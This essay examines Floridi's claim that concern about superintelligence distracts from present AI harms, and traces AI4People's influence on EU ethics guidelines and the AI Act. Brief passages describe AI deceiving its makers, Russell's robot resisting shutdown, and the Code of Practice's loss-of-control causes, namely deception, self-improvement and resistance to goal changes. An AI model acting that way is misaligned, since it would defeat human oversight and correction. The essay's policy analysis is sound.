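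Dignum's treatment of probability is also awkward. She argues that nobody can properly estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, because there is no model of the process, no comparable class of events and no data. If so, nobody can justifiably call the chance negligible either, yet her title goes further than that.

### What the claim needs

Floridi and Dignum's argument that worry about superintelligence does harm depends on several premises. Attention must be limited, and concern about superintelligence must draw it from present harms rather than from unrelated topics. Present harms must also deserve the attention more, which Floridi infers largely from the premise that the distant risk is tiny.

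A little algebra separates these. Suppose an hour of attention does v units of good if people give it to superintelligence and w units if they give it to present harms. Suppose also that each hour on superintelligence takes d hours away from present harms. Then the net effect of an hour on superintelligence is

v − d × w.

If d is 0, worrying about superintelligence is at worst a waste of time, even when v is also 0. If d is 1, each hour spent on that worry takes an hour from present harms, and the worry does harm whenever v is less than w. If d is negative, people drawn in by fear of killer robots go on to take an interest in problems like biased software, so present harms get more attention.

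Floridi's arguments about teapots and turkeys bear only on v, and his figures on water and sanitation bear only on w. Whether the worry distracts from present harms depends on d, and he offers no evidence about d. Someone could accept all his arguments that superintelligence is implausible and still think that worrying about it distracts nobody. If superintelligence is likely and dangerous, attention to it may be justified even when d is 1.

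One can also rank present harms higher without calling superintelligence implausible. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed an argument based on urgency. Its proponents accept that dangerous AI may arrive some day, but they give more weight to existing systems because these already cause concentrated harm and will worsen inequality. This seems to me a stronger basis for Floridi's priorities than his own, since advances in AI capabilities can't refute it.

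Bostrom argues for the opposite ranking, and his argument doesn't require superintelligence to be close. Simeone reports that Bostrom recommends working on "elastic" problems, which a little extra effort can solve much faster or more fully. World peace would be wonderful, Bostrom says, but so many people already work on it that a few more would make little difference. This is a good answer to a list of the world's evils, because an extra hour of work doesn't necessarily do the most good on the biggest problem. But it was a better answer in 2014, when very few people worked on AI safety, and it gets weaker as more people join them.

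### Poverty as the standard

The comparison with world poverty is the most rousing part of Floridi's case and probably the least fair. He accuses three celebrities of forgetting the real evils. One of them is Bill Gates, who may be wrong about superintelligence, but whose foundation has spent billions of dollars on disease and poverty and has run a competition to improve sanitation by reinventing the toilet.

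The standard would also rule out much of digital ethics. The 2015 article lists privacy, online identity, friendship on social media and the right to be forgotten among the changes that deserve philosophers' attention. That right lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, and Floridi had good reason to sit on Google's advisory council on it. But 2.2 billion people without safe water would presumably rank other problems above it. It is at least as much a rich-world preoccupation as the fear of extinction, since extinction would kill the poor too.

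Worry about climate change, which Floridi considers the biggest threat, has faced the same objection. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg has long argued that governments would do more good by spending much of the money for cutting emissions on health and hunger instead. Floridi would presumably answer that people can care about both the climate and the poor, and that a warming planet hurts the poor most. Both replies are reasonable, and people who worry about superintelligence can make similar ones.

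Floridi could partly defend his field on the grounds that digital technology can help against poverty and that bad software often hurts poor people first, as it did in the Dutch and Australian benefit systems. That justifies work on such systems, but not everything in his field. The fairer comparison is between superintelligence and other problems of AI.

### Evidence about the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

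The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, so this concern had plenty of room to fall, which makes the lack of a drop more informative. The experiments suggest that d, as defined above, is close to 0 for public concern.

Survey experiments measure individuals' concern and can't show much about anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes their results as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Respondents can be very concerned about ten problems at once, but a minister can't take a bill on each through parliament in one session. Participants also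 read a few headlines once, which is very different from reading them every week for years. Opinion polls are limited too, since they can show that people care about both bias and extinction, but not which of the two gets funded.

### Money, summits and front pages

A 2023 essay in Noema warned that talk of extinction from AI could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It followed a one-sentence statement in which prominent experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this distraction only among the public.

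In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) analyze the argument about institutions. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from real harms. They ask whether the talk causes the hype, and whether the hype would distract anyone if it did. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and interest, and this led more people to worry about where AI was heading.

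Swoboda and colleagues are equally doubtful that companies use talk of extinction to hide other harms. Corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage the brand, and OpenAI's agreements suggest to them that the company is trying to restrict discussion of all harms. But they concede that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could certainly distract from present harms. This concession matters because executives were prominent in the debate about extinction and, unlike sub-postmasters, get meetings with ministers.

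The clearest sign that the two concerns compete for attention comes from the British summit of November 2023. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter complaining that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and left out the communities and workers whom AI affects most. A two-day meeting has limited seats and hours, so attention given to one concern there is taken almost entirely from the other. The review on anthropomorphism also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms.

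Governments can, however, deal with both superintelligence and present harms. In the week of the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked the whole order, including both measures, in January 2025.

Work on superintelligence may compete for money less with other work in AI ethics than with efforts to reduce poverty, the comparison Floridi makes. Open Philanthropy, for years one of the largest funders of AI safety, also paid for malaria prevention. Without its concern about superintelligence, it might have bought more bed nets, but there is little reason to think it would have funded research on biased software. A convincing study would track grants, parliamentary debates and news stories over many years to see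 whether those on present harms fell as those on extinction rose. It would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which drew attention to all aspects of AI at once.

Simeone offers a plausible explanation of how worry about superintelligence could draw the news media's attention from present harms. She borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the environmental scholar Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as pollution. She reads Floridi as asking people to see the slow violence of digital technology. Bostrom describes spectacular violence, in which a machine could take control of the world within hours. Nixon observes that media prefer spectacle, and that victims whom nobody counts find it harder to get legal protection or redress.

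Simeone's examples of slow violence are prejudiced suggestions in Google's search box and the stereotypes that the language model GPT-3 learned from the internet. Nobody can identify most of the people these harm, so the press has no obvious victim to feature. She compares texts rather than measuring coverage, so her analysis explains how distraction could work but doesn't show how much of it occurs.

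She notes that Floridi's emphasis on doing good with AI could push precautions aside, just as Bostrom's emphasis on avoiding harm can lead to rather impersonal calculations. She also finds that both men distrust science fiction; Bostrom complained that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll".

Simeone suggests that people who care about slow harms might borrow the methods of gripping stories. This seems incompatible with Floridi's wish to treat AI as a normal technology, "neither as a miracle nor as a plague". The Post Office drama may be a reason for him to reconsider, and so may his own output. In 2015 he told readers to look at the quarrel over true AI and pass on, as Virgil tells Dante to do with the souls at the edge of Hell. But he has kept arguing with the people in that quarrel ever since, and his best-known essay on AI is about superintelligence.

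### Near and distant risks

Some critics reject the idea that the two concerns compete. When a Nature editorial in 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His question is a slightly weak reply to someone who thinks attention is scarce, but his point about the connections is more interesting.

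Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), called the division into two camps a mistake and wanted more attention to what links them. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argued that the labels conflate four separate matters: how advanced the technology is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Floridi's contrast works only if these four are aligned, so that present technology does near, certain and moderate harm. Climate change is a counterexample, since existing power stations can do extreme harm over centuries.

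Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, draw a more direct link, arguing that the harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks as well as doing damage now. For example, a society whose members can't agree on basic facts will probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how large their effects are. If the mechanisms are real, people who fear extinction have their own reason to work on the problems Floridi emphasizes. The Noema essay, which starts from present concerns, also suggests that work on them could help against the long-term danger.

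Dignum's post shows how far the remedies overlap. She uses King Midas to explain what goes wrong when an agent has a goal without limits. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so lost his food and his family. Stuart Russell uses the same story in *Human Compatible* to explain why superintelligence could be dangerous. Dignum wants enforceable limits, like a speed limit outside a school, and someone held accountable when they are broken. Independent checks of that kind would have helped the sub-postmasters, and many people who fear superintelligence want them too.

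But the overlap is only partial. A study of how much water data centres use will not reassure anyone who fears a machine with the wrong goal, and research on how a superintelligence might deceive its makers would not have helped the Dutch families.

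## AI4People and the European approach to AI ethics

In February 2018, Atomium-EISMD, a Brussels institute for science, media and democracy, launched AI4People and made Floridi chair of its scientific committee, which gave him a chance to turn his priorities into policy. That November, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018) proposed five ethical principles and 20 recommendations for Europe. Less than a month later, an expert group advising the European Commission adopted the five principles in a draft of its own.

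The framework therefore gave Floridi's ethics a clear route into European policy, but AI4People could influence the Commission without spreading his view that superintelligence is implausible.

### What AI4People proposed

Thirteen people wrote the paper. Most, including Dignum, were academics in law, ethics or computing, but Francesca Rossi worked at IBM, Monica Beltrametti at the internet company Naver, and Patrice Chazerand at DigitalEurope, which lobbies for technology companies in Brussels. Robert Madelin had run the Commission's department for digital policy.

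They describe four opportunities and match each with a risk:

| What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Free people's time for their own interests and projects, as the washing machine did | Old skills lose their value too fast, and the costs fall unequally |
| Help people do more, better and faster | Nobody takes responsibility for what the machines do |
| Help societies cure diseases and share resources better | People hand over important decisions and lose control of them |
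| Help people cooperate on problems such as climate change | Constant nudging weakens people's ability to decide for themselves |

These risks arise when people use AI too much or for bad purposes, which the authors call overuse and misuse. They also warn about underuse. Fear, ignorance or "misplaced concerns" could lead to clumsy regulation, too little investment or a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and people would then miss out on AI's benefits. This resembles Floridi's complaint about distraction, except that underuse hurts people AI could have helped rather than people it is already harming.

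To find their principles, the authors collected 47 from six existing lists. The lists came from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, the Commission's standing ethics advisers (the European Group on Ethics), a House of Lords committee, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaigners. The authors compared the 47 principles with four from medical ethics. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means doing no harm. Autonomy, applied to AI, means people choose which decisions to hand to machines and can take them back. Justice covers discrimination, the sharing of benefits and the protection of social solidarity.

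The four principles covered most of what was in the six lists, but every list also included, in different words, the idea that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and his co-authors therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines two questions that the British sub-postmasters could not get answered: "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

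Medicine may be a poor model for AI, however. Brent Mittelstadt, Floridi's colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in 2019 that doctors share the aim of helping the patient and can lose their licence if they betray it. AI developers have no such common aim and no profession that can expel them, so principles that work among doctors may have very little effect in a software company.

The 20 recommendations partly answer this objection, because many of them would create institutions that could enforce the principles. Floridi and colleagues want an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs, and to keep monitoring them after release. They want people harmed by AI to be able to get redress, perhaps through an "AI ombudsperson" and compulsory liability insurance, which could have helped the families in the Dutch benefits scandal.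 They also want the EU to fund special zones with lighter rules where developers can test AI. These proposals are much more specific than the five tasks at the end of the Aeon essay.

### What happened to Asilomar's warnings

The paper never uses the word "superintelligence" and contains no argument against worrying about it, although one of the six lists discussed the subject at length. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, was founded largely out of concern about advanced AI.

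Under non-maleficence, AI4People reports that the Asilomar principles cite the threat of "recursive self-improvement", the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. It also reports a need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities", and the heading includes the phrase "capability caution". None of the 20 recommendations takes up either warning.

The paraphrase also obscures the meaning of the second warning. Under the Asilomar principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts don't agree on what they are. Floridi's claim that superintelligence is "utterly implausible" is such an assumption. The paper lists the principle among ways to avoid misusing AI, where it reads more like a call to restrain the technology than a call to stay uncertain about its limits.

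Under beneficence, AI4People cites the Asilomar principles for the idea that AI should serve the "common good". The Asilomar principle with that name is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. AI4People applies the phrase to AI in general.

The authors were evidently willing to keep an idea from a single list when they thought it important. Only the European Group on Ethics asked for the defence of solidarity, yet they put that in a heading too and recommended a "solidarity mechanism" to deal with severe risks. So the search for common ground doesn't seem enough to explain why they left out these warnings, even though most of the lists didn't mention them. The omission fits Floridi's views, but 12 other people also signed the paper, and no record shows who made the choice.

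The framework includes some protection against powerful machines. It calls for people to be able to override any decision they have delegated, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Someone who fears superintelligence would welcome this but doubt that it will always be possible. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, unlike an autopilot, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

### From AI4People to the Ethics Guidelines

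The Commission had set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists Floridi among them, along with Mark Coeckelbergh of Vienna and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at Mainz. Three more of AI4People's authors were members: Dignum, Rossi and the roboticist Raja Chatila.

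AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, lists AI4People's five principles and credits the project with having "proposed and justified" them. It also credits the AI4People paper with the term "explicability" and with the idea that being environmentally friendly is a stronger requirement than being sustainable.

The group changed a good deal before it published the final Guidelines in April 2019. It dropped beneficence, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that whether to include beneficence was one of the group's most controversial questions. The group derived seven practical requirements from the four principles, including human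 oversight, privacy and accountability, along with a checklist for developers. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements within weeks.

The loss of beneficence as a separate principle matters for Floridi, who has always wanted people to use AI to do good as well as to avoid causing harm with it. Part of the idea survived in a requirement on social and environmental wellbeing.

### The fight over long-term risks

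The December draft also had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which included artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that such an AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of changes. The group conceded that the probability might be very low, but recommended spending resources on finding out more because the harm could be very high. Floridi mocks this sort of reasoning as "better safe than sorry".

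The draft calls the section "highly controversial" among the members. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and Smuha reports that they were as divided about general AI as the group was. Members were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they couldn't agree whether general AI was such a risk.

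In the final Guidelines, the group kept only a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns and removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might go wrong. In a footnote, it lists general AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible examples of these concerns, and adds that many people find them unrealistic.

Floridi may have been directly involved in this. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and Dignum threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns remained in the document. If true, this is the clearest known case of Floridi using his position to keep superintelligence out of European policy. But the only source for the threat is this report, by journalists who had interviewed Metzinger and other members, and Smuha's account doesn't mention it. Klöver and Fanta also overlook the surviving paragraph when they write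 that the section "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote. The story is still plausible, because Floridi had been calling worry about superintelligence irresponsible since 2015, and Dignum was still arguing against it in September 2026.

### Metzinger and the red lines

Metzinger had helped to write the section on long-term risks, but his main complaint was about companies' influence. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI that hides that it is a machine. Metzinger says industry members then pushed to delete the term "red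 lines" from the whole document.

In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". A few weeks later he told university leaders in Paris that companies were engaged in "ethics washing", as Times Higher Education reported. By this he meant organising ethical debates to delay regulation.

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described the Guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also as the best in the world on the subject. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. Floridi, who also objects to treating machines as if they had minds, might well have agreed. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes another complaint from the op-ed,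 that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had worked with Metzinger on proposed text for the Guidelines, which the group didn't adopt.

Smuha replies to the general charge of ethics washing. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, she writes, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people. The group that wrote the guidelines also recommended in June 2019 that the EU consider binding rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but all of them signed, including Metzinger.

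The point about consensus is weaker than it looks. Although requiring everyone's agreement stops a faction from forcing something into a document, it makes it easier for a faction to keep something out. Industry members could block the red lines this way, and a threat to withdraw would also have worked to keep out the long-term risks.

Metzinger's explanation fits the red lines better than the long-term risks. The two members who reportedly fought the long-term section hardest were academics, and Smuha says that the split over general AI often wasn't between industry and the other members. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who sat in the group as an investor, was also one of the best-known funders of research on existential risk. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) also blames experts, recalling that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019,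 and he adds that the topic is now everywhere.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The Commission set out its plans for binding rules in a White Paper in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised the proposal to check AI systems before they go on sale, but disliked the plan to limit these checks to "high-risk" sectors. They warned that anything without that label could enter Europe unchecked and might later do harm in areas nobody had expected.

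The Commission kept the basic idea in the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021. The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk ones, such as helping decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Some others, such as chatbots, need only a notice telling people they are dealing with a machine, and most AI has no new duties. The Act therefore brought back two of Metzinger's red lines as law, by banning social scoring and requiring disclosure. It does not cover his red line on autonomous weapons, because it excludes military AI.

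This approach suits Floridi, who thinks the danger lies in what people do with AI. But it had a gap of the kind Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had warned about. The same language model can write poems, screen job applicants or help someone break into a computer network, and the 2021 proposal had no rules for such models as a class. The Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added rules for these models.

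The final Act, which became law in 2024, requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and to respect copyright. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

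6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training text),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are words or pieces of words. The largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed the Turing test, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵,

over three times the threshold. Nothing in this calculation depends on what anyone uses the model for. For the most powerful models, the EU had started to regulate capability itself.

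The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned publicly about human extinction, was one of the chairs. It names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists deception, self-improvement and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. Developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report their assessment to the Commission's AI Office before they release a model.

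None of this requires a model to be superintelligent or to understand anything, so Floridi could accept the definition without contradicting his account of AI as agency without intelligence. He would find it harder to accept the list of causes, which includes much of what he has dismissed as science fiction.

The Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

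In December 2026 much of the Act applies, but not the part closest to Floridi's concerns. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since August 2026. The main rules for high-risk uses were due that same month, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. So Europe has enforceable rules on losing control of a powerful model before it has them on software that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud. Someone who shares Floridi's priorities could reasonably complain about that order, although the delay was due more to late technical standards and pressure to cut red tape than to fear of superintelligence.

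### How much was Floridi's doing?

AI4People clearly influenced the 2018 draft, since the expert group said so. Floridi's personal contribution is harder to judge because he wrote the paper with twelve other people, four of its principles came from a textbook of medical ethics, and its material came from six other organisations. But the wording often sounds like him, especially when it describes AI as a "new form of smart agency" rather than as intelligence.

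The expert group also had other sources. Smuha writes that its first theoretical input was the statement by the European Group on Ethics, which a representative presented at the opening meeting. She also says that starting from fundamental rights was an important step towards agreement. The Commission welcomed the Guidelines in a text available as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019). There it appealed to the values in the EU's treaty, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation, all of which were in force before AI4People existed. A European document on AI would almost certainly have covered privacy, discrimination and human dignity without Floridi.

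His influence on the AI Act is even weaker. The Act's preamble refers to the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines, so there is a documented but indirect link from AI4People to the Act. The Act's structure comes from EU product-safety law, which for decades has required manufacturers of things like machinery and medical devices to show that a product is safe for its intended purpose before they sell it. The Act extends this method to AI, and would probably look much the same without the AI4People paper.

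Some of AI4People's recommendations resemble what the EU later did. The Act requires member states to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision, which are similar to the special zones AI4People recommended. But British financial regulators had opened a sandbox in 2016, so the idea was already familiar. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but it is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency like the one for medicines. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a special AI liability law in 2025, though a revised directive on defective products, which covers software, takes effect on 9 December 2026. Without documents linking these measures to AI4People, they show only that AI4People and the EU's lawmakers agreed.

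AI4People continued with a report on governance and then with committees on seven industries, from banking to healthcare, as its *7 AI Global Frameworks* describes. Philosophers probably mattered less by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes debates about AI policy as now "largely divorced from philosophy", compared with the period from about 2015 to 2020, when organisations were publishing lists of principles.

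Floridi's dismissal of superintelligence had less effect than his ethics. If he did threaten to leave the expert group, he helped reduce a page and its footnotes to a paragraph in a non-binding document. Keeping the page would probably not have changed the 2021 proposal, because product-safety law covers products with a purpose and a seller, and general AI had neither. Once there were language models to regulate, lawmakers wrote rules for them within about a year. Under the Code of Practice, developers should now assess the danger of self-improving AI, which the expert group had described in its 2018 draft and later removed.
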